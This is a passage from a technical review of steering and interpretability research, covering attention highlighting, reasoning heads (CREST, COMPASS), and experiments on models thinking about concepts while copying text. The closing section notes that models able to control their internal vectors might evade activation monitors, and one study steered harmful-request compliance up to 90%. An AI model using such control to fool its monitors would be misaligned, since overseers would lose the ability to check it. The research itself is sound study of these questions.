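Activation steering can make a model favor the prompt without any highlighting. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference in the residual stream between questions alone and questions after a contradicting passage, such as one saying that the capital of France is Lyon. Adding this direction pushes the model toward its memory, and subtracting it pushes the model toward the prompt. On their version of CounterFact, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward the prompt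 raised the share of answers that matched the prompt from 61% to 64%. Steering toward memory had a larger effect, raising the share of remembered answers from 36% to 54%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with efficacy, because Lou and colleagues checked the text the model wrote. They also tested steering when nothing contradicted the model's memory. On questions the model had answered correctly every time, steering toward the prompt lowered accuracy to 92%.

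### Who chooses the sentence?

In the tests above, the experimenters knew which sentence to highlight. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had the model choose the sentence. Their method, AutoPASTA, first asks the model to copy out the sentence that supports the answer. A small separate model then finds the most similar sentence in the original passage, in case the copy contains errors. Finally, AutoPASTA applies PASTA to that sentence while the model answers the original prompt.

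Changing the attention weights on a chosen sentence raised Llama-3-8B's rate of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA from 42.6% to 58.1%. Repeating the sentence in the prompt made no real difference (42.1%), so repetition doesn't explain the gain.

Choosing the right sentence contributed surprisingly little, though. Highlighting the whole passage, which takes attention away from the question and the instructions, already gave 54.9%. Some of the improvement may come from answers that follow the passage's wording more closely, which raises an exact-match score.

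The prompt in these tests always included the passage with the answer. On a second dataset, AutoPASTA's lead over an ordinary prompt with Vicuna-7B shrank from 9.5 points to 4.3 when the researchers added four other retrieved passages.

Ge and colleagues used search tools to choose the text for PRISM-Δ on BiasBios. With the best tool, which found 76% of the correct span, Qwen3-4B reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% with the correct span and 79.8% without steering. A simpler tool found 58% of the span and still raised accuracy to 86.4%. Choosing partly wrong text still helps on average here, probably because a wrongly chosen sentence in a biography is usually just less informative.

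Rough highlights can also help with long prompts, where models often miss information in the middle. In one test, only one of 30 passages contained the answer. Highlighting roughly the middle 20 raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 46.7% to 50.3% with SEKA and 52.7% with PRISM-Δ. When Li and colleagues highlighted all 30 with SEKA, scores improved mostly when the answer was near the beginning or end, and sometimes fell when it was in the middle.

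### When the highlighted text is wrong

The "current" facts in CounterFact are false (Garnett, for example, was a basketball player), so an efficacy of 99% means that the steered model prefers the false answer 99% of the time. The test is designed to measure this, but the method would work just as well for an error or a lie, because its formulas don't depend on whether the highlighted text is true.

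Steering can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as in an example that the AutoPASTA paper presents as a success. The question is when the Continental Congress voted to adopt the Declaration of Independence. Without steering, Vicuna-7B answers July 4, 1776, which the benchmark marks as wrong. With AutoPASTA, it answers July 2, the date in the highlighted sentence, which the benchmark marks as correct. But Congress voted for independence on July 2 and adopted the Declaration on July 4. Even according to the passage, the Declaration came two days after the vote.

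The existing tests of bad highlights are mild. When Ge and colleagues replaced 20% of the highlighted tokens in BiasBios with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. But irrelevant tokens don't support a wrong answer, as a false sentence would.

The evidence for activation steering is more direct. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four small models to rely on passages that contradicted what they remembered. The models could still answer questions without a passage, but when the passage contained distracting information, they changed their original correct answers more often than they had before steering. Highlighting should be safer in this respect if the user marks the right sentence, because it doesn't make the model rely more on the rest of the prompt.

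Automatic selection brings the problem back, because the two sentences about Garnett are almost identical and equally relevant to the question. A tool that searches for relevant text has little basis for ranking one above the other. It would have to rely on the word "currently", which anyone can add to a false statement. Like the models that conformed to a unanimous group, the selector receives an assertion without reasons, and steering would then give that assertion more influence over the answer.

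## Finding and steering the attention heads that carry reasoning

Highlighting works when someone knows which text matters. This is harder to know in a chain of thought, because the model writes the text itself and may need more than 100 sentences for one math problem. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) looks for the sentences that determine the direction of the reasoning and the attention heads that attend back to them. Two later methods select heads by other criteria and edit their output.

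### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, on ten hard math problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect chain of thought per problem, averaging 144 sentences.

One problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model starts with 20. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal first, which eventually leads it to 19.

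To measure how much such a sentence matters, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling:

1. They cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. They did the same with the sentence left in.
3. From the first set, they dropped the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

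In the example, the chance of a correct final answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, doesn't detect the jump. After sentence 13 the model has a better plan but hasn't carried it out, so it still gives the wrong answer when stopped there.

The two tests also rank kinds of sentence differently. When the model has to answer immediately, calculations change its answer most. Under resampling, the most important sentences are plans and expressions of doubt, such as those starting with "Wait". An essential calculation can still score low under resampling, because once the model has planned a calculation, it writes it in almost every run. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

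The choice of problems probably makes these turning points look more common than they are. The model gave inconsistent answers to all ten problems, so a single sentence could change the outcome.

### Heads that return to the same sentences

If a few sentences matter this much, some heads may keep attending to them. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are extreme. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems predicted its kurtosis on the other half fairly well (a correlation of 0.67). The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific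 to receiver heads.

Receiver heads attend most to plans, doubts and self-checks. Yet self-checks scored fairly low under resampling, so a sentence can receive a lot of attention and still have little effect on the answer. Across all sentences, receiver-head attention correlated only weakly (0.22) with a sentence's measured effect on later ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention score to a smaller model of the same family and also found that many high-scoring sentences are plans or reflections, which confirms where the heads attend but not that those sentences affect later reasoning or the answer.

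Attention measurements can also mislead. According to *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), some early-layer heads give the reasoning a large attention mass only because it is long, and spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this length effect by averaging over tokens, though they acknowledge that a sentence's position in the text still affects its score.

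A better test is to switch the heads off. Without the 512 heads with the most concentrated attention, out of 1,920, the model's accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. Without 512 other heads, mostly from the same layers, it fell to 37%. Switching off 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the model's reasoning doesn't depend on a handful of them.

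Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later token. This indicates which sentences depend on which. In the example, blocking sentence 12, which questions the answer of 20, had a large effect on sentence 43, which gives the new result as 19. It also had a large effect on sentence 66, which offers leading zeros as a possible explanation for the difference.

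The blocking results correlate with the resampling results at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues call this correlation substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. It still seems too low to trust a link that only one method finds. The model was also never trained with a sentence hidden from it, so the blocking itself may cause some of the changes.

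### Suppressing and enhancing changes of approach

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, a different team from the one behind PASTA, looked for heads linked to backtracking, checking and changes of approach. They call these cognitive heads, and find and edit them as follows:

1. They split each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines. A step counts as "non-linear" if it contains one of ten phrases, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify".
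2. For each head, they train a probe to tell the two kinds of step apart from the head's output at the end of the step. In some heads, the probe is right more than 85% of the time.
3. In the heads with the most accurate probes, they average the output over all non-linear steps, which gives a vector $v$ for each head.
4. While the model reasons, they pause after each step and change the head's output from $x$ to $x - \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ suppresses non-linear steps and a negative one enhances them.

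In one worked problem, an unedited model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 17 steps, writing "Alternatively" after step 9 and trying another approach. Suppressing this switch makes the model continue directly and finish in 12 steps, while enhancing non-linear reasoning after step 10 makes it take 45. All three versions reach the correct answer. In a second problem, suppression reduces the number of steps only from 31 to 29, while enhancement increases it to 84.

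The length of a chain of thought varies from run to run, so the averages are better evidence. Over 100 problems, the model took 22.8 steps on average without editing, and the number of steps changed with $\alpha$. Editing the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes had little effect at any strength. So the selected heads influence how long the model reasons, but it is less clear that they represent a change of approach. A head's probe could be accurate simply because the head attends to the word "Wait" in the step that just ended. Because $v$ is an average rather than a difference between two kinds of step, it also contains whatever the head outputs at the end of any step.

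The full method, CREST, has no strength to tune. It first removes noise from $v$ by keeping only the main directions in which the layer's outputs vary. It then removes the part of the head's output that lies along $v$ and rescales the rest to the original length:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\|x\|}{\|x - (x^\top v)v\|}\left(x - (x^\top v)v\right)$$

For example, if $v$ is (1, 0) and the head outputs (3, 4), CREST removes the 3 and stretches the remaining (0, 4) to (0, 5).

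The table gives some of the results. R1 stands for DeepSeek's distilled models, and the arrows point from the unedited model to CREST.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | AMC23 (math) | 72.5 → 90.0 | 8,951 → 5,584 |
| R1-1.5B | MATH500 | 84.0 → 84.8 | 5,497 → 4,106 |
| R1-7B | MATH500 | 91.6 → 92.4 | 4,020 → 2,661 |
| R1-32B | GPQA-D (science) | 32.3 → 40.9 | 7,600 → 6,627 |
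| Qwen3-30B | LiveCodeBench (code) | 66.5 → 73.1 | 15,307 → 15,317 |

The token savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains. Scores on AMC23 move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the largest gain is seven more correct answers. For R1-1.5B on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, the paper reports a gain of 10 points in one table and 3.3 in another.

Making the model less likely to write words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" achieves much of CREST's reduction in token use without finding any heads. On MATH500, this simpler method cuts token use by 20% in R1-1.5B and 21% in R1-7B, compared with 25% and 34% for CREST. CREST also works best when it edits about 38% of all heads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small, specialized group carries reasoning.

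### COMPASS: a direction for correct answers

CREST shortens reasoning that a model already writes. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) starts with models told to answer directly. The prompt for Qwen3-4B includes the instruction "Do not show any working or explanation."

The model answers a set of training problems this way, and COMPASS records every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, it computes the average output before correct answers, $\mu_+$, and before incorrect ones, $\mu_-$. The direction from one to the other is

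$$\theta = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}$$

Steering adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Every head has such a direction, but pushing most heads along it does nothing useful. COMPASS therefore estimates how each push would affect the first token of the answer. Let $\Delta p$ be the frequency of each possible first token in correct answers minus its frequency in incorrect ones. The score of a head is

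$$s = \Delta p^\top W_U W_O\,\sigma\theta$$

where $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the head's output to the residual stream and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. Correct answers tended to start with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. Suppose "To" opens 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the dollar sign opens 10% and 50%, and a push on some head raises the token score of "To" by 2 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 1. The head then scores 0.4 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 1.2.

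The formula leaves out how later layers change a head's contribution, so COMPASS considers only heads in the last few layers, where the omission matters least. It steers the eight highest-scoring heads.

In one example, Mary has 30 sheep. Half of them give 1 kg of milk each per day, and the other half give 2 kg each. Llama-3.1-8B answers 15 kg. With COMPASS, it writes "To find the total milk collected, we need to", works out 15 kg for the first half and 30 kg for the second, and correctly answers 45 kg.

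On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Direct answer | COMPASS | Prompt for written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

Dutta and colleagues report that COMPASS uses 20–70% fewer tokens than prompting the model to write out its reasoning. On SVAMP, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B needed 68 tokens instead of 224. On the harder MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B used 515 tokens instead of 788, but its accuracy rose only from 42.4% to 45.2%, while written reasoning raised it to 47.0%. They didn't compare COMPASS with a prompt asking for a short derivation, which might save as many tokens.

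The "correctness direction" may be a direction for showing one's work. Llama's direct answers on GSM8K averaged 93 tokens, so some already included working, and those were probably correct more often. Sorting answers by correctness would then partly sort them by whether the model wrote a derivation. Dutta and colleagues conclude that steering makes the model begin deriving an answer instead of stating one. Prefilling the answer with "To" would be a natural control, but they don't report it.

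Their tests show that the direction matters. Reversing it in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 47%, from 65% without steering. Steering eight heads gained 18.7 points, and steering only one gained 10. The evidence for the choice of heads is weaker. On MATH-500, steering the selected heads raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering random heads from the same layer raised it to 41.1%. The difference is about 20 of the 500 problems.

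These results don't show that reasoning normally passes through these heads. The settings chosen for Llama and Qwen had $\alpha$ of about 16 and 26, so the intervention was many times larger than the head's natural variation. COMPASS also needs training problems with answers that a program can grade, and Dutta and colleagues tuned its strength for each dataset. The GSM8K settings worked well on altered versions of the same problems, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.4%. On competition problems, settings from another math dataset raised Llama's accuracy only from 21.5% to 22.7% and doubled the length of its answers.

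Steering toward correctness was much less successful in a model that already writes out its reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target and to backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a chain of thought, probes could tell correct from incorrect attempts very well, but steering along the same kinds of direction hardly helped. At best, steering attention heads corrected five of 256 answers and made three or four others wrong. Even a vector optimized to make correct answers more likely gave no consistent gain. The model is very small, and Nwadike and colleagues chose heads differently, but the result fits the view that COMPASS gets a derivation started and does little to improve one.

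### When to steer

An intervention can come too late if the model's behavior is already settled. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using behaviors such as complying with harmful requests and siding with users who were in the wrong. They sampled ten responses per prompt. For 23–88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behavior, some responses showed the behavior and others did not. In these cases, the behavior was presumably settled during reasoning.

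To see when a behavior becomes likely, Kortukov and colleagues resampled the rest of the response after every sentence and recorded how often the behavior followed. They trained a probe to predict this frequency from the residual stream at the end of each sentence. The probe correctly judged whether the behavior was more likely than not in 64–91% of cases. A probe trained only on final answers did much worse early in the reasoning, but the gap narrowed toward the end.

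This is a problem for activation steering because concept vectors often come from finished text. A direction that represents "the model has complied" may not represent "the model is going to comply". CREST's vectors come from steps that already contain a word like "Wait", so they may have the same weakness, although steering with them does change the length of the reasoning.

Kortukov and colleagues steer by selecting sentences instead of editing vectors. The model writes ten candidates for each sentence, and they keep the one for which the probe predicts the highest or lowest chance of the behavior. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering in one direction lowered compliance with harmful requests from 70% to 29%, and steering in the other raised it to 90%, without making any responses unusable. Activation steering was often stronger in the largest model, but in gpt-oss-20b it made almost all responses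 unusable on three of the six behaviors. Sentence selection made at most 18% of responses unusable, also in gpt-oss-20b. It takes more compute, though, because the model writes about ten times as much text.

This is only indirect evidence about timing, because the method intervenes at every sentence and the researchers didn't compare early with late steering. In the number puzzles, Nwadike and colleagues found that steering at more points changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

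### What a head outputs and where it attends

Attention steering changes a head's attention weights, whereas CREST and COMPASS change its output, which can add something that no token in the text supplied. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer selected for COMPASS is the last one, so the edit cannot affect any later layer, and the attention weights at the current token stay the same even if the model writes a different word. They can change only at later tokens, once the new word is part of the text.

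Changing where heads attend can also help during reasoning, at least if the emphasized tokens change along the way. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) combines a plan with attention steering and keeps updating which tokens to emphasize. This worked better than the same plan without attention steering and, in a smaller test, better than emphasizing the same tokens throughout.

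Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, compared attention steering with activation steering. They altered the numbers in one step of a chain of thought and selected cases where the model ignored the error and still answered correctly. They then tried to make the model use the altered step, so a wrong answer counted as a success. On a set of math problems, multiplying the attention weights on the step by 100 in one layer succeeded in 8–22% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a direction to the step's residual stream vectors succeeded in 14–60%. They computed this direction by comparing steps that affected the answer with steps that didn't.

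They also tried the reverse, making a model ignore an altered step that had misled it. Setting the attention weights to zero in one layer corrected 24–43% of the answers, and subtracting the direction corrected 54–69%. But a random vector of the same size corrected 30–48%, so almost any disturbance of the step seems to help. The attention edits were fairly weak because the model could still attend to the step in every other layer.

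Adding the direction nearly tripled the attention the step received, and subtracting it reduced that attention by about a third. The edit therefore changed both the contents of the step's vectors and how much later tokens attended to them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

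## Telling a model to think about one thing while it writes another

An instruction in the prompt can change a model's internal vectors without anyone editing them directly, even when the text the model writes stays the same. For example, someone might ask a model to think about aquariums while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." If the model copies the sentence correctly, its output won't mention aquariums, so researchers have to look for any effect inside the model.

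### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine Claude models. (Jack Lindsey is an Anthropic researcher, not the Lindsay who compared attention in psychology and machine learning.) It works as follows:

1. The model reads "Tell me about aquariums", and Lindsey records the residual stream at the last token before the reply.
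2. Lindsey does the same for 100 unrelated words, such as "desks" and "honey", and subtracts their average. This removes what all such prompts have in common and leaves a concept vector for "aquariums".
3. The model copies a sentence while following the instruction "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or the same instruction with "Don't think".
4. At each token of the copy, Lindsey computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept vector. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

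About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the similarity was clearly higher with "think" than with "don't think", though it was slightly above zero even with "don't think". All the models showed the same basic pattern, but its strength varied a lot with the word and the sentence.

Promises and threats worked almost as well as commands. "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" produced a higher similarity than the same sentence ending in "punished". Lindsey got very similar results by telling the models that thinking about the word would make the user happy or sad, or would lead to a donation to charity or to terrorists. But the difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt only used the word in a positive or negative phrase, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". So the models respond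 to whether the prompt makes thinking about the word desirable, not just to a "don't" near the word.

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the similarity returns to its baseline by the final layer, where the model determines the next token, so the concept has almost no effect on the copied text.

### Intensity, position and layer

Replications found the same gap in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The gap showed no clear trend with model size, but each family had too few models to rule one out.

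Another replication, on Gemma 3 27B, suggests that cosine similarity understates the effect. The shift in similarity was small compared with the ordinary variation among unrelated words. The effect was much clearer with a separate model trained to describe internal vectors in words. A language model rated how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 54.4 with "think", 1.2 with "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned the concept.

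Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned the experiment into a benchmark. They tested 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters on six abilities:

| Ability | Example or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | "Think about bread while you write" | All models succeed |
| Weakening | "Do not think about bread while you write" | Most return to roughly the level without an instruction |
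| Intensity | "Think at intensity 3 out of 4 about bread" | Most put the four levels in the right order |
| Position | "Think about bread only at the end of the sentence" | Most succeed, best at the end |
| Coverage | Strength on the kind of word where the effect is weakest | Varies widely |
| Layer | "Think about bread only at layer 20 of your 40 layers" | All models fail |

The results for intensity are surprisingly good. A correlation of 1 means that a model always puts the four levels in order, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B both reach 1.00 after rounding. But models fail at choosing a layer. The best model scores 0.054 standard deviations, while scores for strengthening a concept go up to 16. This isn't very surprising, because ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn which of its layers does what. Kowalski and colleagues also point out that most of the effect appears in the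 later half of the network, and that a layer can't write to earlier layers.

They combine the six abilities into one score. Each ability first gets a value $p$, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. The combined score is based on the geometric mean of the six values:

$$S = 2\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 p_6)^{1/6} - 1$$

The scores run from 0.059 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.538 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Every model gets about 0.5 for choosing a layer. A model that weakens a concept to exactly the level it has without an instruction also gets 0.5 for that ability, although it has arguably done what the instruction asked. Even with perfect values for the other four abilities, such a model would score only $2 \times 0.25^{1/6} - 1$, or about 0.59. The top score of 0.538 therefore doesn't mean that the best model has about half of the control it could have.

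Size doesn't predict the score, and within most families newer models score lower. Gemma 4 31B weakens concepts more than any other model, but it scores only 0.249 because it strengthens them so little. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in newer models may have moved into forms their measures don't detect. The ability seems to develop without training aimed at it. In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

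### The Jacobian lens

A concept vector can only detect a concept that the researcher thought to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool that ranks the whole vocabulary instead. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they compute a matrix

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

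Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final}}(t')$ is the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each component of the final vector would change if one slightly changed each component of the earlier vector. They average this table over positions and over 1,000 samples of text. To read a vector, they compute

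$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where $W_U$ turns a final vector into token scores, as in COMPASS, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. The averaging matters because a vector can favor a token in one context for reasons peculiar to that context.

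Suppose the residual stream has only two components and the vocabulary only two tokens, "lemon" and "wall". At a middle layer, the model represents "lemon" in the first component and "wall" in the second, but by the final layer it has switched them. If the middle vector is (3, 1), then $J_\ell$ turns it into (1, 3). If we leave out the rescaling, "lemon" scores 3 and "wall" scores 1, so the softmax gives "lemon" a probability of 88%. The logit lens, an older tool, applies $W_U$ directly to the middle vector, so it would wrongly rank "wall" first. The two lenses agree in late layers, where the model already uses its final format.

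Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of vectors one can build by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Together, the J-lens vectors can usually produce any residual stream vector, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment of the model. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the residual stream's variation. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless compare the J-space to a "global workspace" in the brain, partly because swapping its contents can change a model's answers.

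The lens can only find concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Citrus fruit, silent arithmetic and counting

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence about the painting. They applied the lens at "ook", the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. Some layers also produced words about the side task itself, such as "thinking" and "imagery". In the last few layers, the lens output changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

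In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The top words went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. This is more interesting than the fruit result because the model had to compute "nine" and "seven" rather than take them from the prompt.

The last task was to silently count the characters in each line of a passage while reading it. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43 and other nearby numbers, so the count seems to be approximate. When a number came first in the lens for Claude Opus 4.5, that number was correct between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on how the instruction described the task.

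Instructions to think about something while writing seem to add a label to the model's internal vectors without changing how it represents the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "Python" rose in the lens output. But a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

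### Does "don't think about it" backfire?

The white bear effect, where trying not to think of something brings it to mind, is named after experiments that Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 1987. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes one explanation, which is that people have to keep the bear in mind to check that they aren't thinking about it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Claude models by varying the instruction. The table shows how often the concept, or the answer to the arithmetic problem, came first in the J-lens at any layer and token:

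| Condition | Example | How often it came first |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | – | Almost never |
| Ignore | "Citrus fruit is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but well below a bare mention |
| Bare mention | The prompt names citrus fruit but gives no instruction about it | In most trials |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about citrus fruit" | About as often as with a bare mention |
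| Focus | "Concentrate on citrus fruit while you write" | Slightly more often than with a bare mention |

A model told not to think about something clearly thinks about it more than a model given no instruction, and Gurnee and colleagues base their claim of a white bear effect on this comparison. But a prompt can't forbid a thought without naming it, and naming it alone produces nearly the whole effect. The prohibition itself therefore seems to be useless in these models rather than counterproductive.

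Given the bare-mention result, most of the effect of "concentrate on citrus fruits" could come from the words "citrus fruits". The same goes for the arithmetic, since the model apparently often solves a problem in the prompt whether or not anyone asks for the answer. The "ignore" condition is better evidence that instructions matter, because it names the concept but lowers its presence well below that of a bare mention. However, when the replication on 14 open-weight models tested the same wordings with concept vectors, they gave no more control than "think" and "don't think".

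Other claims of a white bear effect have the same problem. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained probes to detect forbidden concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes detected a forbidden concept much more strongly than one that was absent from the prompt, but generally no more strongly than one the prompt openly mentioned. Some of the probes read the average of all token positions, or only the positions of words related to the concept, so they may have detected the forbidden word in the instruction. When the probes read only the last token, the effect peaked at layer 3 and faded in later layers.

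Mann and colleagues measured the probability of the forbidden word itself, which is closer to the output. In most of the nine open-weight models, "do not mention X" made X more likely immediately afterward than after a long stretch of other text. But a word is often more likely to reappear soon after it first appears. To show that the prohibition backfires, they would have needed to compare it with a prompt that mentions X without forbidding it.

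### Is anything left over?

Studies also disagree about whether a model told not to think about a concept still represents it more strongly than if the prompt had never mentioned it. Lindsey found that Claude models do, and Gurnee and colleagues found a large difference. The difference was small in the open-weight replications, and Kowalski and colleagues report that most models reduce the concept to the level it has when no instruction is given.

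Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Lindsey used cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the residual stream vector. Kowalski and colleagues used the projection, which is the cosine similarity multiplied by the vector's length. Suppose the concept vector points along (1, 0), and the residual stream is (1, 10) without an instruction and (1, 5) with "don't think". The projection is 1 in both cases, so the concept seems no more present than usual, but the cosine similarity doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Something like this happens in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, where "don't think" leaves the cosine similarity above its usual level but shortens the vectors. Cosine similarity is arguably the more relevant measure, because most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it.

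Kowalski and colleagues also score each model at the layer where it weakens the concept most, so a model can score well even if the concept remains stronger than usual in other layers. In at least six of the 25 models, the concept remained stronger than usual even at the best layer.

The J-lens results differ for a similar reason. In one test of Sonnet 4.5 with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept appeared among the top five words at some layer and token in nearly every trial. Kowalski and colleagues applied the lens to 13 open-weight models and checked the top ten words at one layer per concept. In 11 of these models, the forbidden concept appeared in fewer than 10% of trials. Searching many layers gives a concept more chances to appear, though the models themselves may also differ. Overall, a small residue seems common, but there is no good reason to expect the same amount in every model.

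When Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens showed "damn" as well as "bridge". Across the 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials with "don't think", and words starting with "fail" appeared in 93%. Neither appeared in any trial with "think". In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the figures for "don't think" were 30% and 17%.

In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". Gurnee and colleagues are rightly more cautious, because they haven't shown that words like "damn" result from the failure rather than just from the instruction. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with. If "damn" were just as common when the model did keep the concept out, it couldn't be a reaction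 to failure.

### The copied sentence hardly changes

In the test with 40 concepts, Sonnet 4.5 and its base model copied the sentence perfectly every time. In the replication on 14 models, the Qwen and Gemma models gave the correct sentence a high probability under both the "think" and "don't think" instructions. An instruction can therefore greatly change measurements inside a model while barely changing its output.

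Some of this stability comes from the design of the experiments. The replication on 14 models prefilled the sentence, so the models couldn't write anything else. Kowalski and colleagues discarded copies that differed too much from the original. In the Gemma 3 27B replication, where the model wrote freely, 712 of 2,500 responses with "think" were not exact copies, compared with only four with "don't think". Most of the 712 differed because the model had worked the concept into the sentence. The analysis left out inexact copies, so it probably excluded the cases where the instruction had the strongest effect.

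In the four inexact copies with "don't think", the original sentence contained the forbidden word or a closely related term, such as "bubble wrap" when the word was "plastic". The model paraphrased the sentence to avoid it. When Gemma was told not to think about bread while copying "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." It apparently treated "don't think about bread" as "don't mention bread".

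Copying also makes the next word almost certain, so a small push toward another word is unlikely to matter. The same internal change might have more influence on a story or an open question. Kowalski and colleagues did test a harder task, in which Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. The concept was still detectable in all but perhaps the hardest problems, and the instruction had no measurable effect on accuracy, which ranged from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest.

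### Control, tagging or a stored task

If models can deliberately control their internal vectors, that might help them evade tools that monitor those vectors, which is one reason the question matters. Tests of this have given mixed results. But the experiments above have simpler explanations than deliberate control.

Lindsey suggests that the model tags some tokens as worth attending to. The instruction "think about aquariums" would change the key vectors of certain tokens so that attention heads draw more information about aquariums into the copied sentence. SEKA does something similar from outside the model by amplifying the keys of highlighted text. A model needs a mechanism like this to follow ordinary requests to talk about a topic, and "think about" may activate the same one.

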